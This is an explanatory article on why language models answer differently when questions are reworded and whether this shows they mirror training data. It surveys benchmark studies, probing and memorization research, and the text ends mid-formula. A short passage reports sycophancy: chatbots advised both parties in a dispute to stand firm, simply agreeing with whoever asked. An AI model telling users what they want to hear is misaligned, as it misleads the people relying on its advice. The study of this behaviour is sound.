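# Why language models answer differently when a question is reworded, and whether that shows they only mirror their training data

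## Background: how a prompt becomes an answer, and what "mirroring" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their answers often depend on how a person words the question. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from law. Someone wants to bring a small claims case against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks which office to file against. The model correctly answers "Yes" to "Is this a courts question?" Given the same facts, it also answers "Yes" to "This is not a courts question, correct?", which is wrong and contradicts its other answer.

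Some readers take contradictions like this as proof that the model has no internal picture of the case and only reproduces the kind of text that followed similar wording in its training data. Others think a model can have such a picture but use it inconsistently. This disagreement is part of a wider one about what language models learn. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes one side as holding that networks superficially mimic their training data, and the other as holding that they build models of whatever process generated the data. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* cites a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

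### From prompt to answer

The prompt is the whole text a model receives before it answers. The program cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. All these numbers together make up the model's internal activity for that prompt. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities. The program uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure until the answer ends.

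A language model therefore answers a question by continuing a text. Lecture slides from Stanford use the example of judging whether a sentence is favourable. The model is given the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", and the answer is whichever of "positive" and "negative" is more probable as the next word.

There are two common ways to pick the token. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines greedy decoding as always taking the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn.

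The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, a model learns to guess the next word, according to Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025). An algorithm runs through enormous amounts of text and, after each guess, adjusts the model to give more probability to the word that actually came next. The result is a base model. Developers then train it further, on sample conversations and on judgments of which answers are better, to produce a post-trained model, which acts as an assistant. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models learn their own strategies during training. Producing a single word takes billions of calculations, and the strategies are buried in those calculations, so developers mostly do not understand them. Because nobody writes the strategies by hand, reading the program's code cannot settle what a model has learned.

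A toy example shows how little has to change inside a model for its answer to change completely. The numbers are invented. Suppose that after "What is the capital of Australia?" only two continuations are in the running, and treat each as a single token. "Canberra" scores 2.1 and "Sydney" scores 2.0. The formula raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each score and divides by the total:

P(Canberra) = e^2.1 / (e^2.1 + e^2.0) = 8.17 / 15.56 = 52.5%

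Sydney gets the remaining 47.5%. Suppose that rewording the question as "Which city is Australia's capital?" adds 0.2 to Sydney's score and leaves Canberra's unchanged. Canberra now scores 2.1 and Sydney 2.2, so their percentages swap. Under greedy decoding, the model's answer changes from "Canberra" every time to "Sydney" every time. Under sampling, the share of correct replies falls only from about 52.5% to about 47.5%, and a user who tried each wording once or twice couldn't notice the difference.

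The example doesn't show where the extra 0.2 came from. It could arise early, in what the model computes about Australia, or late, in the readout, the steps that turn internal information into a particular answer in a particular format. An outside observer sees the same flip in either case.

### What "mirroring" can mean

In its narrowest sense, mirroring means repeating memorized training text word for word, which models do with some texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured the probability that a model, given a passage from a book, would produce the next 50 tokens exactly. Two of Meta's models, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, appear to have memorized most of several books and all of a few, although the amount a model memorizes varies widely from book to book. Testing only for exact matches misses some copying. *Estimating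 near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports a passage for which a model's measured probability of producing the exact wording was zero, but its probability of producing a version within five small edits was 86%.

A wider sense of mirroring is distribution matching, in which a model produces each continuation about as often as the training text would in that context. If nine in ten writers who begin a certain sentence finish it with "Canberra", a model that matches the distribution gives "Canberra" a probability of 90%. Pretraining pushes a model toward this because its prediction score is best when its probabilities equal the real frequencies. But the definition covers only outputs. The 90% could come from a table of phrases and counts, or from a computation that represents where Australia's government sits and how often people get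 it wrong. Concluding that a model has no picture of the world because it mirrors text in this sense therefore requires a further argument about how it arrives at its probabilities.

Post-training can also pull a model's answers away from the frequencies in text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked post-trained models open-ended survey questions 200 times each. On the question about occupation, the answers of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, were about as varied as an even split between two answers. Those of Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, were about as varied as an even split among 46. Two models that differ this much can hardly both be matching the spread of occupations in ordinary text.

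A third use of "mirroring" is for agreeing with the asker. In *The Mirror Problem in AI*, Tuncks played both parties to a quarrel over credit for a creative project. The chatbots advised both the person who had taken the credit and the person left out to stand firm and get a lawyer. The test was informal, but researchers have studied this tendency at length under the name sycophancy. Such prompts differ in who is asking and what that person wants to hear, both of which can stay the same when a question is reworded. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared the effects of social pressure and wording on models that handle images as well as text. On a log-odds scale, the rate at which models gave in varied 2.1 times as much between kinds of social pressure as between wordings of the same pressure.

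A model can also lean toward the word "yes" when the prompt expresses no opinion to agree with, as Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. This is a response-form effect, in which the answer word, its label or the order of the options influences the answer. The two "Yes" answers about the small claims case might come from such an effect or from the assumption built into the second question, and the pair of answers alone does not show which.

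### Internal representations and world models

An internal representation is a pattern of activity inside a model that carries information about something and that the model uses to produce its output. Researchers use one set of tools to test whether a pattern carries information and another to test whether the model uses the pattern.

To find information in a model's internal activity, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activity to predict some fact, such as whether a review is favourable. If a very simple probe succeeds, the information was there in an accessible form, but the model may not use it. For example, Li and colleagues imagine a network in which one part of the activity tracks the world perfectly, but the later layers use only the other part.

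So in a second kind of test, researchers change the activity and watch the output. Li and colleagues describe an early case from 2017, in which a network had learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote favourable text when the researchers held that neuron at one, and unfavourable text when they held it at zero. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* reports a similar experiment on Claude. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern for Texas became active before the answer "Austin". The researchers replaced it with the pattern for California, and the answer became "Sacramento".

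In the version of this test called activation patching, researchers copy internal activity from one run of a model into another. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, used it on attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. They recorded the average activity of certain heads on prompts such as "The capital city of Japan is". Then they multiplied that activity by a constant and copied it into runs on prompts such as "Japan:", which don't specify a task. The model named the capital more often than before. Copying activity from prompts about currencies did not have the same effect, so the gain depended on what the activity carried, not just on disturbing the heads.

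A world model is a set of internal representations that hang together well enough to support answers to many different questions about the same matter. That is a middling sense of a term that, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) observes, has no precise definition. Li and colleagues propose a weaker one and illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the network's input is a camera picture, and the model of the world is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains this model if a simple function can read the position off its internal activity. In symbols, for every state w of the world,

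φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

where α takes the picture, f is the network's computation up to some layer, g is the simple reading function, and φ gives the true position on the plan. Two further conditions keep the definition from being trivial: a comparably simple function must not be able to read the position straight off the picture, or straight off the network's output. By this standard even the single neuron in the review network is a world model, of one fact about the writer. Perfect performance, on the other hand, is no guarantee of one, since a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table.

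In stronger senses of the term, a world model must do more than record how things stand. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, requires an internal model that predicts how an environment changes over time and in response to actions. Mitchell describes a scale, proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that runs from a look-up table through a map of the solar system and a clockwork planetarium to a full simulator. The map is enough to find which planet is nearest the Sun, but only the simulator can be used to work out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Two people can therefore agree on every experiment and still disagree about whether a model "has a world model". Some researchers even include consistency across wordings in their definition of the term, which would settle part of the dispute by definition.

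### Three sources of differing answers

Two answers can differ because of random sampling, because of the wording, or because the prompts asked for different things. Only differences due to wording count as prompt sensitivity, which is how much a model's answers change when the wording or layout of a prompt changes but its meaning does not.

Random sampling is the easiest to check for, by repeating the same prompt. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this at a fixed temperature in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. In one case, a model's answers differed about 7% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17% of the time when it changed. Even with greedy decoding, repeated runs of one wording differed in correctness in up to 4.9% of cases, because the software and hardware that run a model do not always compute exactly the same numbers.

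Real differences in what was asked are harder to exclude. A paraphrase is a rewording meant to keep the meaning, and the attempt can fail. "What is Australia's main city?" looks close to the question about the capital, yet Sydney is a defensible answer to it. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a prompt as having several possible readings, each with its own probability:

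P(answer | prompt) = sum over readings of P(reading | prompt) × P(answer | reading, prompt)

If rewording a question makes one reading of it more likely, a good answer should change too. Researchers therefore check that their paraphrases keep the original meaning. Faghih and colleagues used other language models to filter their paraphrases, and human annotators agreed with the filter on about 97% to 98% of the pairs they examined. In the few remaining pairs, the rewording may have changed the question.

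Kunievsky and Evans (2025) quantify the separation in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*. They take several purposes a user might have, word each one in several ways, run each wording repeatedly, and give every answer a numerical value. They then split the total variance into variance between purposes, between wordings of the same purpose, and between repeated runs of the same wording.

The Canberra example shows that the effect of wording depends heavily on the decoding method, even when the model's internal scores are the same. If "Canberra" counts as 1 and "Sydney" as 0, and the two wordings are used equally often, the variance between wordings under sampling is 0.025² = 0.000625 out of a total of 0.25. Wording therefore accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation under sampling, but all of it under greedy decoding.

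### Four views of the variation

Researchers and critics explain the effect of wording in four main ways, and a single model might fit different explanations on different questions. The first is that the model reproduces text associated with the wording, without representing the subject itself, so a new wording brings up different text. The second is that the model has one stored representation of the subject but uses it unevenly, so some wordings bring out an answer that others miss. The third is that the wording acts earlier, by changing what the model represents, for instance about who is writing and what sort of reply the situation calls for. The fourth is that the language model contains many partial models of the world instead of one, and different wordings engage different ones.

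## How much answers change when only the wording changes

The largest early estimates of prompt sensitivity came from changes in formatting. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that trivial formatting changes could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites this result among many similar ones. Later studies disagree about how much of this sensitivity comes from the models and how much comes from how researchers scored them.

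### How scoring can inflate the effect

Researchers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Few have time to read thousands of replies, so they use programs to score the model. For a multiple-choice question, a program can compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and count the most probable one as its choice. For an open question, a program can search the reply for an expected string. Both methods can mark a model wrong even when it can answer the question correctly. For example, a program searching for "B" would reject the reply "the second option, evaporation". If new instructions lead a model to phrase its replies differently, its score can fall even though its answers stay the same.

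Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring shortcuts. They tested four small open models and three commercial ones on six benchmarks, three multiple-choice and three open-ended. For each benchmark they used twelve prompt templates, which varied the wording of the instructions, the option labels (letters or numbers) and the way they asked for the answer. They used greedy decoding throughout. They scored the replies twice, first with the usual shortcuts and then with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which used the question, the correct answer and the reply to judge whether the two answers meant the same thing.

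On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the probability shortcut, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The models' rankings were also more consistent with the judge. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates (1 means the same order every time, 0 means no relation) rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder set, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

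If poor scoring causes the instability, a judge should add little on the MATH benchmark, whose scoring program already recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions. The rank correlation there was 0.96 whether the program or the judge scored the answers. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues also tried GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got nearly the same results.

Another measurement artifact comes from the wording of the options. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on three versions of the same documents: the original English, a Spanish translation, and English translated into Spanish and back. The two English models had read the same facts in different words, but on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, the model trained on the original English scored 72.3% and the one trained on the back-translated English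 scored 70.0%.

Their remedy, ParaEval, gives every option, right or wrong, up to five further phrasings and scores it by whichever phrasing the model finds most probable:

score(option) = max over phrasings of log P(phrasing | question)

The program then picks the option with the highest score. On ARC-Easy, the two English models scored 70.4% and 70.3%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely next sentence, a 4.4-point gap became a 1.3-point gap in the other direction. When the researchers rephrased only the correct option on ARC-Easy, accuracy rose by about 8 points in their smallest models, and when they rephrased only the wrong options, it fell by about 12. The models tended to prefer short, familiar terms, such as "Streak test" rather than a description of dragging a mineral across a tile.

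These comparisons assume that models trained on the same documents know the same things, although translation could make that untrue. In support of the assumption, the smallest English and Spanish models scored 33.1% and 33.2% on ARC-Easy when they had to write their own answers. The effect is not entirely an artifact, because the scoring rule misjudges what a model knows as a result of the model's own preference for some phrasings of an answer over others, which is a response-form effect.

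### Stable averages, unstable answers

Hua and colleagues also asked human raters to judge whether one model's answers were correct under all twelve templates, using a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions overall, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. This share ranged from 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to 52% on GPQA Diamond.

The researchers read these figures as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But on the remaining 27% of questions, a model was right under some templates and wrong under others, and no string-matching program was involved. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely changed from template to template, yet its correctness changed on 7 of the 50 sampled questions (14%).

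A model's accuracy can stay the same while many of its answers change, because gains and losses cancel. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When the questions are reworded, it gets ten of those 80 wrong but correctly answers ten it had missed. Its accuracy is 80% both times, although 20 answers have changed from right to wrong or the reverse. This is often acceptable to someone choosing between two models, but the average is little help in predicting whether rewording a single question would change the answer.

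Agreement on correctness can also be high because a model is consistently wrong. The raters' 88% on SimpleQA came from GPT-4.1-mini, which answered only about 16% of that benchmark's questions correctly when Faghih and colleagues tested it. Most of that agreement must therefore come from questions it kept getting wrong.

### Rewording the question itself

The templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* changed only the instructions around a question. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions themselves in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and 34 models answered every version. They kept the answer options in their original order because order alone can change which one a model picks.

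On average, the models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions across the six wordings, but they rarely gave three or four. Consistency varied widely between models. Among those with more than about 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the more accurate models were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models, the correlation was negative (−0.51) because some of the weakest gave the same wrong answer whatever the wording, so consistency alone is poor evidence of knowledge.

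The models' rankings hardly changed when the questions were paraphrased, but most scores fell. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original questions. One possible reason is that the original wording was in the models' training data.

Faghih and colleagues let models write free answers, which removes the options as a source of trouble. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics, using greedy decoding. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points, but single answers were much less steady. The results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models they tested, show the contrast:

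| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with more than one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

On the two factual sets, an outcome could be right, wrong or "not attempted", so a model that answered wrongly in one wording and declined to answer in another also counts as having changed. Some of the instability is therefore in whether the model attempts an answer rather than in which answer it gives. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were steadier, but their outcomes still changed with the wording.

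Percentages like these are hard to compare across studies, because they depend on how many wordings the researchers tried. Lunardi and colleagues found that the share of questions with more than one answer rose with each paraphrase they added, and they took the steady rise as a sign that the paraphrases were sound. But that share cannot fall as paraphrases are added, because a question that has already received two different answers stays in the count whatever the model answers next.

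The number of wordings also affects what Faghih and colleagues call the reliability gap, the difference between how often a model is right on at least one wording and how often it is right on all of them. In some cases, counting a question as solved if any wording succeeded added about 30 points to a model's accuracy on the original wording. They take this as a sign that the model has knowledge it does not reliably retrieve. Luck can also widen the gap. A model with an independent 10% chance of being right on each wording would be right at least once in six wordings on 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% of questions. Such luck is plausible when only a few answers are possible, but much less so when the question asks for an obscure name or date.

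### Wordings chosen because they cause errors

Most studies use whatever paraphrases a language model writes. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model to write paraphrases of factual questions, rewarding those that kept the meaning, differed from the other candidates, and led a second model to answer wrongly. A paraphrase received no reward if DeepSeek-V3, used as a judge, classified its meaning as changed.

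The researchers then paraphrased questions that the models had answered correctly in the original wording. Llama-3.1-8B got 55% of its TruthfulQA questions wrong when given one paraphrase from the trained generator, and 87% wrong at least once when given five. GPT-5 made far fewer errors on the same benchmark, at 6% and 15%, but on SimpleQuestions it got 26% of the questions wrong at least once when given five paraphrases.

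Many of the failures did not require a search. An untrained paraphrasing model of the same size caused Llama-3.1-8B to fail on 34% of the TruthfulQA questions with one paraphrase and on 74% with five. Training the paraphrasing model raised the one-paraphrase figure much more than the five-paraphrase figure. The five-paraphrase figure is a worst case, and describes an unlucky user or a determined attacker better than ordinary use.

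In the same paper, Yu and colleagues wrote eight paraphrases of each SimpleQuestions item and kept the ones that passed the meaning check. Qwen3-8B answered 21% of the paraphrases correctly. It was right on at least one paraphrase for 38% of the questions, but on every paraphrase for only 6%. After further training on paraphrases from the generator, the share of questions it got right on every paraphrase rose to 17%, while the share it got right on at least one fell to 35%. The extra training mostly made the model more reliable on questions it could already answer some of the time.

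### When the paraphrase changes the question

In a search for harmful wordings, the judge may miss a paraphrase that slightly changes the question's meaning. The second model may then answer the new question correctly but be marked wrong on the old one, and the generator receives its full reward. Training can therefore favour mistakes by the judge as well as real failures by the model. Yu and colleagues list judge error among their limitations, and they used the same kind of model check in their evaluation.

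Ordinary paraphrases can also change the question, as in the example of Australia's "main city", and how often they do depends on which model writes them. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the judge accepted only 65% of the paraphrases by the small model Qwen2.5-3B, but 96% of those by the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3-4B reached 98%, but largely by writing near copies of the original, which hardly test anything. Researchers therefore have to balance the need to change the wording enough against the risk of altering the question.

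Faghih and colleagues filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning of the original, as well as any that shared 80% or more of their words with it.

Even a few undetected faulty paraphrases can affect the stricter measures. If 4% of paraphrases change the question, and each question has five paraphrases, then about 18% of questions (1 − 0.96⁵) have at least one faulty paraphrase, assuming the faults are independent. Not every fault would change the answer, so the faults affect at most 18% of questions, and probably far fewer. Faghih and colleagues also repeated their analysis with several judges and a stricter filter, and reached the same conclusions. Lunardi and colleagues did less checking and say that their paraphrases need further validation, so their estimate of 15% to 30% is less certain.

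### Separating wording from chance

When a model's answers are sampled, chance alone can look like prompt sensitivity. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time in either of two wordings. If it is asked once in each wording, one answer will be right and the other wrong 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A researcher who asked only once per wording would wrongly attribute all of these differences to the wording.

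Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, separate the two much as Kunievsky and Evans did. They asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 different prompts, and ran every combination 100 times. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas. The researchers then treated each score as a sum:

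score = overall average + model + prompt + (model × prompt) + run

The fourth term covers cases where a prompt suits one model better than another. The last is the variation between repeated runs. The shares of the variance were:

| Source of variation | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Most of the rest came from particular pairings of model and prompt. The 36% mainly reflects differences in what the prompts asked for, rather than in how they were worded. Five of the prompts added a strategy, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person or warning it against generic ideas. Four others made only minor changes to the basic request, such as rewording it, reordering the information or adding typing errors, and they produced about the same originality as the original prompt.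 So the study shows that prompts can strongly affect a model's answers, but it gives little evidence that small rewordings do.

Several of the paraphrase studies used greedy decoding because it removes most of the chance variation. But it also exaggerates small shifts, as the Canberra example showed. Sampling repeatedly with each wording avoids both problems, because researchers can then compare how often each answer appears.

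*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) includes a test of this kind. The researchers gave models small emergencies in which a person or animal is in little danger and an object is about to be damaged. In one, a Labrador stands in five centimetres of water beside an e-book reader that has just fallen in, and the model must say which it would deal with first. To check that their results did not depend on the phrasing, the researchers had another model rewrite all 285 prompts, and dropped 23 rewrites that at least one of two judge models rejected. Four recent models then answered each remaining rewrite four times, and the researchers compared these answers with four answers to the original.

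The share of answers that put the person or animal first changed by one to six percentage points. GLM 5.3 Flash went from 17.4% to 19.5%, for example, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.7% to 11.7%. All eight confidence intervals, two for each model, included zero, so the researchers found no reliable shift. Even when GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered the same original wording four times, each switched between the two actions on more than a third of the prompts. Anyone who asked only once in each wording could easily have mistaken this variation for sensitivity to the wording.

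Li and colleagues acknowledge some of the result's limits. They do not claim it holds for arbitrary rewording, and their rewrites kept every fact and the order of the two actions. For Jev 1.13, a model built to choose between fixed options, the interval ran from a 22-point fall to a 10-point rise, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect. Like average accuracy, overall shares can also stay level while answers to individual prompts change in opposite directions.

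### Repeats and close variants in the newest models

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models released as late as November 2026 on questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A variant might rename the people, reorder the clauses or rearrange the picture. Variants keep the logic of the task but can have different answers, so they aren't strict paraphrases. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

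The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would be right on all 16 tries if it made four tries at each of the four questions in a family. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on all 16.

Some of this drop is expected, because a small chance of error adds up over 16 tries. A model with a 97.8% chance of success on every try would get all 16 right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right on only some tries.

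The persistent errors were often confined to one version of a task. In most families where one of the 12 best models made any error, all of its errors were on just one of the four versions. Different models often failed on the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined.

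So small edits can still make the strongest models fail, but the exam doesn't show how many of these failures are due to wording. Changing a picture may make it harder to see, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models got all 16 tries right between 83% and 97% of the time. The questions were also selected for difficulty, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had got wrong while the test was being designed.

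## First view: the model reproduces text tied to the wording

On the first view, a language model stores text, or statistics about text, and the wording of a prompt determines which part the model reproduces. In the small claims case, the model answers each question with the kind of reply that usually follows a sentence like it, and nothing inside the model makes the two replies agree about the courts.

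### The stochastic parrot argument

The best-known statement of this position comes from a paper on the costs and risks of ever larger models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine but "without any reference to meaning". The paper calls such a system a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means involving chance).

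Bender, Gebru and colleagues based their argument on linguistics. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but training text contains only the forms. They concluded that a program that learns from text alone has no access to meaning and writes without a model of the world. They argued that its output seems coherent because people habitually interpret a text by imagining what its author knew and wanted to convey, even when there is no author. They also cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding, and took the results to show that models had been using the cues and understood nothing.

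Those experiments are the closest the paper comes to an argument from rewording. It doesn't claim that variable answers prove a model lacks a world model, or that models only copy whole passages. Stitching produces new sequences, and the paper treats leaks of specific training data, such as personal information, as a separate risk. It also accepts that what models learn about linguistic structure raises interesting questions. The models it discusses, including BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, came before ChatGPT.

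Emily Bender still holds to the main claim. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) writes that the models behind today's chatbots are still "only manipulating linguistic form". When a benchmark seems to show reasoning, she argues, the system is modeling how word forms are distributed in text and producing likely next words, which the testers interpret as reasoning. She also told TIME that anyone who expects a machine-learning system to learn what is not in its training data is "expecting magic". The process she describes is closer to matching the distribution of words in text than to reproducing text verbatim.

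### The wording as a key

Bender's article compares current chatbots with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA followed handwritten rules. If a user's message contained the word "everybody", the program could reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" A message that said "all my friends" instead would not have triggered that rule. Language models get their linguistic information from training text rather than handwritten rules, but Bender regards this as a difference in complexity.

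A program that only counts which words follow a phrase can answer differently when a question is reworded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "The capital of Australia is" occurs 100 times in a collection of text, followed by "Canberra" 90 times and "Sydney" 10 times. "Australia's capital is" also occurs 100 times, mostly in careless travel writing, followed by "Canberra" 40 times and "Sydney" 60 times. A program that looks up the phrase and returns its most common continuation will answer "Canberra" to the first wording and "Sydney" to the second. It stores a separate entry for each phrase and has no entry for Australia that would make the answers agree. They will agree only where people who use different wordings happen to write the same thing.

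Most real prompts do not occur word for word in the training text, so a model of this kind would have to use passages that merely resemble the prompt. If only near-identical wording counts as a match, the model has no answer to most new questions. With looser matching, every question about Australia's capital could lead to the same entry, however it is worded, but that entry would then work much like a representation of the subject. Unless matching depends closely on wording, this view therefore differs little from the second one, on which the model has a single stored representation and uses it unevenly.

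### Memorized books

The clearest evidence that models have memorized text comes from books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* covers 200 books and 14 models. Llama 3.1 70B could produce a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the book's first few words. In passages that make up 43% of the book, it had at least a 50% chance of continuing a 50-token prompt with exactly the right 50 tokens. For comparison, a model that gave the right token a 90% probability at every step would produce 50 correct tokens in a row only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

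*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that the same model, when given the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, wrote hundreds of pages of the book nearly word for word. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) used a related Llama model to reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens. They recovered more of popular books than of obscure ones, probably because popular books appear more often in the training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested commercial chatbots and obtained 76.8% of the Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, without bypassing either model's safeguards.

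Good guessing cannot explain these results. The researchers who studied the 200 books also tested Llama on a novel published in 2025, after the model's training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every 50-token stretch of it had a probability below 10⁻¹³ percent.

When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a longer passage from a book it had trained on, they could recover more of the text that followed. This fits particularly well with the idea that specific wording triggers recall. The gains levelled off, though, and the researchers could not recover some parts of most books with any passage length they tried. All of these experiments used the books' own words as prompts, so they don't measure how quickly recall declines when someone rewords the opening.

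### Facts learned in one direction

The reversal curse extends the argument from passages to facts. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the test. The researchers had GPT-4 write names and descriptions for invented celebrities and paired them at random, so that no model could have already learned the facts. The training sentences always put the name first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and always put the description first for others. When a prompt reversed the training order, the model was no more likely to produce the right ending than random words.

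One would expect this if the model had stored the sentence, because the opening words would then prompt the rest, but the last words would not prompt the opening. If the model had stored a link between a person and a film, it should be able to produce either one when given the other.

More data does not solve the problem by itself. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists in models trained on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the pattern that a few things come up often in text and most come up rarely, so a rarely mentioned fact may appear in only one order.

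Later work traces much of the effect to how models are trained. Next-token training on the Barrington sentence trains a model to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, which learns by filling in missing stretches of text. On one reversed task, GLM was right about 80% of the time and Llama never was. Further training with a different method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names and similar phrases left intact. These models did far better on reversed questions.

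The reproduction view easily explains why training on reversed text works, since the model has stored a second string. GLM's result is harder to explain this way, because it suggests that a model can learn both directions without being shown both. One-way access is also weak evidence about what a model stores. A printed phone book records who has which number but is nearly useless for finding a name from a number.

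Reversing a question is also different from paraphrasing it. "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" and "What did Daphne Barrington direct?" have different answers, although the same fact answers both. The reversal curse therefore shows that a model's access to a fact can depend on which part of it the prompt supplies. It doesn't show whether two wordings of the same question draw on different stored text.

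### Three predictions

Every view in this dispute allows for some variation, so the reproduction view must predict where the variation will occur. It makes three testable predictions.

*Answers are steadier on wordings that appeared in training.* If a model reproduces text tied to the wording, it should do best on wordings it saw in training. Most models score lower on MMLU when the questions are paraphrased, which fits this view if the original questions were in their training data. But familiar wordings are often also clearer, and a model that understood the questions would also do better on clearer wordings. To separate the two explanations, researchers need models whose training text they know.

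*Shifts between wordings follow shifts in the text people write.* Let P be the probability a model gives to an answer after a certain wording, and f the share of the training text in which that answer follows that wording. Then for any two wordings,

P(answer | wording 1) − P(answer | wording 2) ≈ f(answer | wording 1) − f(answer | wording 2)

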